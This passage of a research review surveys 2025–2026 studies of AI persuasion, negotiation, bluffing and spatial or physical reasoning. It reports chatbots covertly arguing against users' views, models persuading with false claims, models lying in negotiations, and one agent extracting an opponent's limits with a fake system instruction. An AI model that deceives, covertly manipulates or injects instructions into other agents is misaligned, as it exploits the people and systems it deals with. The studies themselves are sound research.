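These results apply to typed conversations between strangers, where a canvasser used to meeting people can't rely on tone of voice, eye contact or the awkwardness of saying no to someone's face. The chat platform also slowed the human persuaders down. It disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in arguments they had prepared, and it did not let them type while waiting for a reply.

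Some evidence suggests that AI can influence people by voice too. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about feminism, and their opinions moved toward feminism even when the model wasn't told to take a side. The study had no human persuaders to compare with, so it is still unclear whether AI would keep its lead over people in speech.

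### Donations, and what remains after months

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, and someone who gives away 60 pence of a survey bonus might still refuse a monthly direct debit. Still, the AI's effect was more than three times that of professional fundraisers working for a cause their firm knew well.

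In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

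Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that only 36 to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A single conversation can still matter if it comes just before a decision, but there is little sign that it permanently changes what most people think.

### Speed, volume and truth

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders send replies of about 55 words after about 92 seconds. AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.6 points.

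The limits on speed and length also cut the number of factual claims AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The researchers think these claims gave AI its advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A close fit between group averages doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how a particular conversation will go. The experiment also changed speed, length and claims together, so it can't show which of them gave AI its advantage.

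Two other results favor the claims as the explanation. The number of claims was more closely related to the persuasive effect than the number of words was. And when the AI had to slow down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

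The data fit three explanations for why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might persuade a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Whether the claims were true made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims did (R² = 0.75). People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information in the 2025 experiments, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. False claims seem to work about as well as true ones, and a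 model that produces many claims quickly will get more of them wrong.

Research on conspiracy theories supports the emphasis on facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that only one instruction, to persuade without factual evidence and arguments, greatly weakened AI's ability to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Larger reductions in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

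*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also provides evidence against a simple version of this account. The study tested seven models on American participants in 2025. On an immigration policy, AI conversations raised the share of supporters by 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. But instructing the models to rely on information gave no overall advantage. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that made more use of named sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged the listener to do something specific were. That last finding is only a correlation, and a model may suggest writing to a politician once the listener has started to agree. The drop for GPT-5 is stronger evidence because it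 came from a randomized comparison.

Facts also seem to matter less for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the models to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised the share by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, whereas most of the extra signatures came from people who had, and who may have needed only a reason to sign that day rather than more information.

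### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In 2024, it looked as if larger models would be little more persuasive than existing ones. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2024) compared single written messages from 24 models. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to have an edge mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, so models that already do both have little left to gain in a short message.

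AI persuasion has more room to improve in conversation than in single messages. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. A conversation with AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Each tenfold increase in model scale added about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect.

Post-training made a larger difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equal in scale, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in scale.

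The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Using more than 56,000 conversations, they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence, which required no extra training, added 2.3 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive.

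Many of these gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model with all the most persuasive settings would have an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be false.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered American voters who used it for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began covertly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government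 payment to everyone. It did this only in passing, when the conversation turned to a related topic such as jobs or money. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

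The chatbot had few chances to persuade users. Forty percent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and later added economic news and suggested questions to create more. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The lack of chances was only part of the problem, because users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

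Comparing 1 point with 21 somewhat understates the covert method's effect. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by then, and persuasion fades. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. The chatbot also had instructions to be restrained. A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but even this mild version led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

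These results are consistent with those from the contests with debaters. They show that being better than an expert in a 14-minute argument has little effect if such arguments rarely happen. AI's lead in persuasive ability can therefore be much larger than its lead in practical effect.

### How much of this is social modeling?

Someone who makes 37 claims in a conversation doesn't have to know which of them the listener will care about. This is the main reason to doubt that AI's success at persuasion shows that it understands the people it persuades.

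The best direct test is a task by Moore and colleagues in which a persuader tries to get a program that ignores rhetoric to choose a particular one of three proposals. With only some of the facts, the program chooses the wrong proposal, and with all of them it would choose another wrong one. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold certain others, and the right selection depends on the program's information and preferences. When persuaders could see that information and those preferences, OpenAI's o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When persuaders had to find them out by asking, people won 29% and o3 won only 6%, no better than revealing facts at random. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

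When real people acting on their own preferences replaced the program, o3's weakness nearly disappeared. Without being told anything about its listeners, o3 persuaded 43% of them, compared with 37% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, it asked listeners what they knew or wanted less than once per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion may not require much theory of mind.

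The small benefit of personalization supports the same conclusion. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the listener, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Other results are more favorable to personalization. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 with access to personal data about its opponents was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored donation appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

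There is a reasonable case that this kind of persuasion does count as social modeling. Human persuaders also rarely asked real listeners about their views, only 1.3 times per game, so if it doesn't count for AI, it mostly doesn't for people. When AI had to write at the same speed and length as the coached debaters, it lost its lead but still matched them, and they are some of the best arguers in the world.

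The post-training results also suggest some social knowledge, since a model that can pick the most persuasive of 12 replies, given the conversation so far, has learned something about how people react. Personalization may add little because most people respond to the same arguments. If so, the small gains are weak evidence that models are bad at understanding individuals.

Both cases fit the view that AI knows a great deal about what persuades people in general but has shown much less skill at finding out what would persuade a particular person. The clearest evidence of this weakness is o3's failure, but that evidence is limited because the model dates from April 2025 and its listener was a program that never volunteered anything, which is unlike almost any real conversation. Skill at persuading a particular person may matter more among people who know each other. A friend or a family doctor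 can draw on years of knowledge about what someone fears and whom they trust, and the contests that AI won were all against strangers.

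## Can AI systems bargain and bluff?

In the few experiments with skilled people, a leading language model has bargained about as well as, or better than, trained business students. Among models from the same company, stronger ones tend to get better terms. It is less clear whether they succeed by understanding the other side. Models often identify what their counterpart wants but fail to use that information, and good arithmetic or a habitual style of bargaining can explain many of their results.

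Negotiation is a stricter test of social modeling than persuasion because the other side has something to lose. Negotiators have hidden limits, make counteroffers and may lie about how far they can go, whereas listeners in a persuasion experiment have little reason to hide what they think.

### What the other side's limit is worth

Suppose someone is selling a used desk. The seller won't take less than $60, because a neighbor has offered that much. The buyer won't pay more than $100, the price of a similar desk elsewhere. The $40 between the two limits is the surplus, and the price determines how it is split. At $80, each side gains $20. At $65, the buyer gains $35 and the seller gains $5.

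Now suppose the buyer can make only one offer, and the seller will accept any offer at least $5 above their minimum. The buyer thinks the minimum is equally likely to be $60 or $80. Offering $65 gains $35 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $17.50. Offering $85 always works but gains only $15. A buyer who can tell the two kinds of seller apart offers $65 to one and $85 to the other, and gains $25 on average, which is $7.50 more than a buyer who always offers $65.

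When a deal has several terms, understanding the other side can also increase the surplus. If delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5, including it adds $10 for them to share.

But a negotiator can get a good price without understanding the opponent. A buyer who never offers more than $65 does just as well against the $60 seller as one who worked out the seller's limit. Success can come from understanding the opponent, calculating well or using a fixed style that happens to suit the situation, and most experiments can't fully separate these.

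### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether models can use a correct understanding of their opponent. Language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date, color and warranty. Each side had private priorities among these terms. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

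The agents understood the lists, and their written reasoning usually named the other side's priorities correctly. But having a list did little to help an agent. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal deal, sellers averaged 0.45 without a list and 0.40 with one, a drop that could be due to chance. Buyers without a list did better when the seller had one, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.65. Informed sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

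This is like the Rock, Paper, Scissors player who predicts every move and still gains nothing from it. The models were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and stronger models may make better use of the information they have.

AI does better when people have a reason to be candid with it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some of the pairs had finished, a language model interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. This suggests the model could find trades that suited both people once they had told it what they wanted. An opponent would have had to infer this from people with a reason to hide it.

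AI models have become much better at the calculations that bargaining requires. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining exercises adapted from business school courses, GPT-4.1's calculations were correct only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2's were always correct. But a model can bargain tolerably even when most of its calculations are wrong. Grok 3 got middling results in the exercises with an accuracy of 15.3%.

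### Warm and firm styles

The largest study of negotiating style is a competition led by researchers at MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another 180,098 times over such things as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

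Warm agents earned less from each deal but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but reached fewer. One agent told to use "ruthless tactics" did poorly because others kept walking away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

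The overall winner seems to have relied more on calculation. Its instructions were to prepare for every negotiation by weighing each issue and deciding when to walk away. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent the other agent a fake system instruction to list its offers from opening to final, with a promise that its opponent would not see the answer. Few people would fall for this, so the trick's success is little evidence of skill at reading people.

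### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market, which ran at the same time without human intervention. In two of them, each person had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

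For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people Haiku represented mostly didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. They could compare the results of all four markets but didn't know which model had produced which. Few people know what a broken bike should sell for, so they might have missed a human agent's mistakes too.

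The models were assigned at random, so the experiment shows that the model caused the difference in results. It can't show whether Opus understood its opponents better, calculated better or simply asked for more. Opus priced a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku priced it at $40 and sold it for $35. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the asking prices people had chosen.

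However, a stronger model does not always get the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini cut the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against other companies' models.

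Models seem to have bargaining habits that can matter more than ability. When the same model played both sides under the same kind of instructions, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. The patience that the instructions gave each agent mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain.

### Bargaining with people

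There is little evidence on how AI does against skilled human negotiators. The best comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had students at an elite American business school bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, which would be about $24 of the $40 in the desk example. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance.

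GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property exercise, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In the job exercise, it had extra software that prompted it to track the other side's preferences and plan its tactics, while the students had just been coached on how to trade concessions. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5 was at least competitive with trained students, but not that it was clearly better.

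Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found trained students comparable to professional negotiators. But a classroom exercise differs from a deal in which a professional has weeks to prepare and a business relationship to protect. The 108 negotiations, all with one model, are also a small sample next to the nearly 19,000 conversations in the contests between AI and expert persuaders.

The much larger experiments between AI agents can't fill this gap. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to other people. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) points out that models, especially smaller ones, sometimes get low prices through odd moves that would probably stall a negotiation with a person.

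### Bad deals and missed deals

Language models have often been too eager to agree. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an early test in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate improved an agent's payoff by 20%. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for studying such risks, AI agents buy food for customers from agents representing restaurants. Its experiments test whether the order of proposals biases the buyers and whether fake credentials or psychological pressure can lead them into bad trades.

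Stronger models avoid the most basic mistakes. In the supply contract negotiations, Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models agreed 19.2% of the time to contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest group never did. The strongest models also bargained slightly longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75.

AI systems can also miss worthwhile deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against an extremely stubborn simulated seller. GPT-5.4 reached a deal in 6.6% of negotiations, while a much smaller model trained specifically to bargain did so in 40%. The smaller model also earned a higher reward, so GPT-5.4 was missing worthwhile deals, not just avoiding bad ones. The smaller model's success suggests that training can correct much of this weakness.

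Models from late 2026 may have fewer of these problems, but the newest model identified in the bargaining experiments is GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026.

### Bluffing

A buyer who says "I can't go above $70" when their limit is $100 is bluffing. In negotiations between models, Zhu and colleagues used other language models to identify lies, and found lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when a deal had several terms and 50% when it covered only price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Lying more than the opponent was associated with a larger share of the surplus, by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying.

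In poker, a bluff is a bet on a weak hand meant to make the opponent fold. A careless player may make the same bet by mistake. *Poker Arena* (2026) therefore uses a language model to check whether a player's written reasoning shows that it knew its hand was weak.

Even deliberate bluffing is weak evidence of social modeling, because a program can calculate how often to bluff without considering what its opponent is thinking. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a superhuman poker program that approximates a strategy no opponent can beat in the long run. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all far below its level. By May, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported that language models could play at an expert level without extra training or a solver, a program that computes such strategies.

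Models that are good at poker aren't necessarily good at other games of deception. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player poker, with both players' cards revealed after each hand so that models could learn an opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 won the most, while Gemini 3 Pro lost more than it won.

However, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first across about 31,500 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and everyone discusses whom to suspect before voting someone out. It did well both as a werewolf and as a villager, so it could hide its role and help find the werewolves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* notes that models can spot a player whose votes don't match their public claims.

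Werewolf tests social modeling more directly than poker, because players talk, lie and try to catch liars. But Gemini 3 Pro also came first in chess, which involves no conversation or hidden information, so general skill at planning may explain part of its success. The rankings also don't include people. In the word game Decrypto, human pairs did better than the models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that when people and models play together, taking turns to speak may favor the models.

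People and AI have competed directly in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them. Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning, so its results depended on both. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics in people's and models' messages, such as reassuring an ally, and relates them to success in the game. This method can show which tactics are associated with winning, but a player who sends a reassuring message may understand the ally's fears or may just reassure everybody.

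## Do AI systems understand space and everyday physics?

In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics right, but only about half of a set of questions about ordinary photos and videos. People got more than nine in ten of those questions right. The best models are now close to people on many standard spatial puzzles, and one has matched them at working out how the rooms of an apartment connect. The models are much less reliable at judging size, depth and fit, and at predicting what is about to happen.

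### Calculating physics and seeing it

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the solver has to find the size of the disturbances at a given height just above the surface. This requires simulating the flow with the standard equations, using a given Reynolds number, which indicates how prone the flow is to turbulence. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 92% without it.

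The ordinary questions come from a test in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). One question is whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars in a photo. Answering it only requires comparing two lengths, but the photo has no scale, so the viewer has to estimate both while allowing for distance and angle.

These are different abilities because the hard part of each problem comes at a different stage. In the fluid problem, someone has already turned a physical situation into numbers and a precise question, and the method is well known. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research and point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory and decided what question to answer with it. With the parked cars, turning the situation into quantities is nearly the whole task. Most people can do it without being able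 to explain how, and very few of them could simulate the fluid. A high score on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other.

### Four kinds of question

Perspective-taking questions ask how a scene looks from another position. Suppose a photo shows a can of meat near the camera and a box of pudding behind it. Someone who looks across the table from its left side will see the pudding on their left and the meat on their right. The meat was in front of the pudding and is now to the right of it, so a respondent who answers from the camera's position will get it wrong. The example is from SpinBench, a test of viewpoint changes that Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2025) built in *AxisBench*.

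In a mental rotation task, the viewer stays still and the object turns. Suppose a toy car faces the camera and then turns 135 degrees clockwise, as seen from above. After the first 90 degrees it points to the camera's left, and after the other 45 it points away from the camera and to the left. The respondent must pick the picture that shows this final orientation from several options.

Building a map from video also requires memory. In a test from *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models watch a video that moves through a simulated home. They then see a new picture, taken from a spot the camera never visited, and have to give the direction of an armchair that is out of view. They must recognize where the picture was taken, remember where the armchair was, and relate the two positions. An answer within 15 degrees of the correct direction gets full credit, one within 30 gets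 two-thirds, and one within 45 gets a third.

Questions about physical events often come as pairs of videos, and the respondent has to say which one is impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one video, but reappear somewhere it could not have reached in the other. Psychologists use the same idea with infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes IntPhys, an early test that applies this idea to AI, with separate sets of videos on whether objects keep existing, keep their shape and move along continuous paths.

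### The record from 2025 to late 2026

Early results were poor. In SPACE, a 2025 set of tests based on animal and human psychology, leading models performed near chance on several classic animal tests.

By November 2025, results were more mixed. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models on eight sets of spatial questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-5 averaged 43 and people averaged 86. GPT-5 was about as good as people at estimating sizes and at describing where objects in a picture are relative to one another. But on a set that requires combining several images, it scored 20 and people scored 96. On one test of three-dimensional mental rotation, it did worse than guessing. When asked to count stacked blocks, it counted only the visible ones and left out those that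 had to be behind or beneath them.

GPT-5's good results call for some caution. On one of the two sets where it came closest to human scores, people scored only 67.5, much lower than on most of the others.

SpinBench, from December 2025, helps explain why models struggle with viewpoints. People got 91.2% of its questions right. Many of the 37 models tested tended to answer from one fixed viewpoint, and they sometimes gave contradictory answers when a question about "left" was reworded as the equivalent question about "right". Models did worst on the questions that took people longest, so some of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

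*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on real photos of cluttered scenes with about 21 objects each. The best model scored 54.9% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 87.6% for people. When they had to write their own answers, the best model scored 40.9% and people scored only 64.9%, which suggests that many of the written answers were hard to specify or grade.

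On GST-Bench, published in August 2026, people scored 79.1, the best model scored 42.7, and guessing would score 20.0. The human score is based on only 20 questions per task. More importantly, the best model was Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, and the researchers didn't test any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

Newer models do much better on the older tests. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September on 55 sets of visual tasks, including four of the eight that Cai and colleagues had used. The model scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, where people scored 95.8, and 89.6 on questions about three dimensions or several views, where people scored 94.1. The human scores came from the original papers, so the people and the model may have worked under different conditions.

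GPT-6 Astra had more trouble with precise geometry. Its error was about 40% larger than a specialized vision model's when it estimated how far away things were in a picture, and 2.3 times as large when it rebuilt a scene in three dimensions from several views.

The October results seem to contradict each other. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. But on Andon Labs' Blueprint-Bench 2, which requires drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos, Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586.

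| Test | Best model tested | Model's score | People's score | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets from Cai and colleagues, Nov. 2025 | GPT-5 | 43.1 | 86.4 | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice from Wasi and colleagues, Feb. 2026 | InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 87.6 | 0.48 |
| GST-Bench, Aug. 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 79.1 | 0.38 |
| 3D and multiview questions from Rasheed and colleagues, Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 94.1 | About 0.93 |
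| Humanity's Sixth Sense, Oct. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 93.1 | 0.54 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2, Oct. 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | 0.586 | 1.00 |

The fourth figure is based on an assumed guessing score of about 25%. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, the guessing score is 6.6%, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored without seeing the pictures.

### How a tie and a wide gap can both be right

Part of the difference arises because the two benchmarks tested different models. On Blueprint-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.265, or 0.45 when normalized to the human score. That is close to the 0.38 that its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored on GST-Bench. The two benchmarks may give fairly similar results for models from around the start of 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon might score far higher on GST-Bench than any model in that benchmark's published results.

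That can't explain the gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where the models were new. GPT-6 Astra's normalized score was 0.54 there and 0.85 on Blueprint-Bench 2. This difference has more to do with what each test rewards.

Blueprint-Bench 2 mainly scores how the rooms connect. Half of the score is the number of connections that the drawn plan and the true plan share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the hall of a real apartment opens onto the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and the living room opens off the kitchen. A plan that puts the living room off the hall instead shares three connections with the true plan, out of five that appear in either, so this part of its score is 0.6. Most of the rest depends on how many rooms and doors there are and how they are distributed. A mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, even though its left and right are reversed.

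Many questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense depend on details that such a score does not measure, like whether something will fit or which way it is facing. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) found the same split in November. Models recovered the relative layout of a scene better than its actual measurements in all 54 combinations of model and scene type. A model can correctly place the mug between the lamp and the book and still misjudge whether a hand would fit in the gap.

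Matching the human score is also less impressive when people find the task difficult and unfamiliar than when they do it every day. On Blueprint-Bench 2, people were far from perfect, probably because few people ever draw floor plans from other people's photos. They also drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, while the agents worked through all 50 and carried a notepad of lessons from one to the next. Similarly, on GST-Bench, people scored only 41.5 at estimating the distance to an object out of view. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.0 on one version of that task, although it was far behind people at giving the object's direction.

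Humanity's Sixth Sense, on the other hand, probably overstates people's ability slightly. Reviewers cut 3,466 draft questions to 522 and kept only those whose answers they all agreed on, which removed many questions that people would have disagreed about. But their stated rules did not favor questions that models got wrong, so the selection is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 40 points between people and models.

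The same model can also score very differently on tests that sound alike. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 78% of the simulated navigation tasks in the study by Rasheed and colleagues, but only 30.3% of those in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*.

### Predicting physical events

Most of these tests use scenes in which nothing moves except the camera. Tests of intuitive physics measure whether a model can judge what is possible or predict what will happen next. IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in 2025, is a harder version of the test with the ball and the screen. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), it covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through one another. When it came out, people were nearly perfect and most models did about as well as guessing,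 but those models are now well over a year old.

Pairs of videos are useful because a system can sometimes answer a question about a video from its general appearance, without following the events. For MVP, another test from 2025, Krojer and colleagues paired nearly identical videos that have opposite correct answers to the same question. A model has to get both right. With two possible answers, random guessing succeeds only 25% of the time, and giving the same answer to both never succeeds.

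Physics-IQ, also from 2025, tests video generators by giving them the start of a real recording and comparing their continuation with what happened. The generators of early 2025 did poorly, and how realistic their videos looked had little to do with how well they followed physical laws. For example, a video of pouring paint can look realistic even though the amount of paint in the can never changes.

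Some researchers hope to do better with world models, systems that predict how a scene will change. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from video by predicting hidden parts of it. It predicts a compressed description of the missing part instead of the exact pixels, so it doesn't have to compute the position of every leaf on a tree to predict where a ball will go.

A model trained to predict video doesn't answer questions in words, so researchers can measure how far an impossible video departs from its predictions, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read its internal activity. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used 216 videos to train probes that separate possible events from impossible ones. The results suggested that the relevant information lay mostly along two or three directions in the model's internal activity.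 This is evidence that video training can produce some representation of physical possibility. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information when it predicts, and a probe trained on so few computer-generated scenes may not work on real-world video.

Humanity's Sixth Sense reports the most recent results on physical events. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 61% of questions about the physical cause of an event and 53% of those about what would happen next. People correctly answered 97% of all the questions about time and causes. In one of these questions, respondents watch a video of someone switching a track by hand and have to say what happens as a result.

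Misjudging which way something was facing was the most common reason models failed to predict what would happen next, accounting for 42% of those failures. A model that thinks a parked car is facing left will predict that it drives off to the left, even if it understands how cars move.

### Seeing or reasoning?

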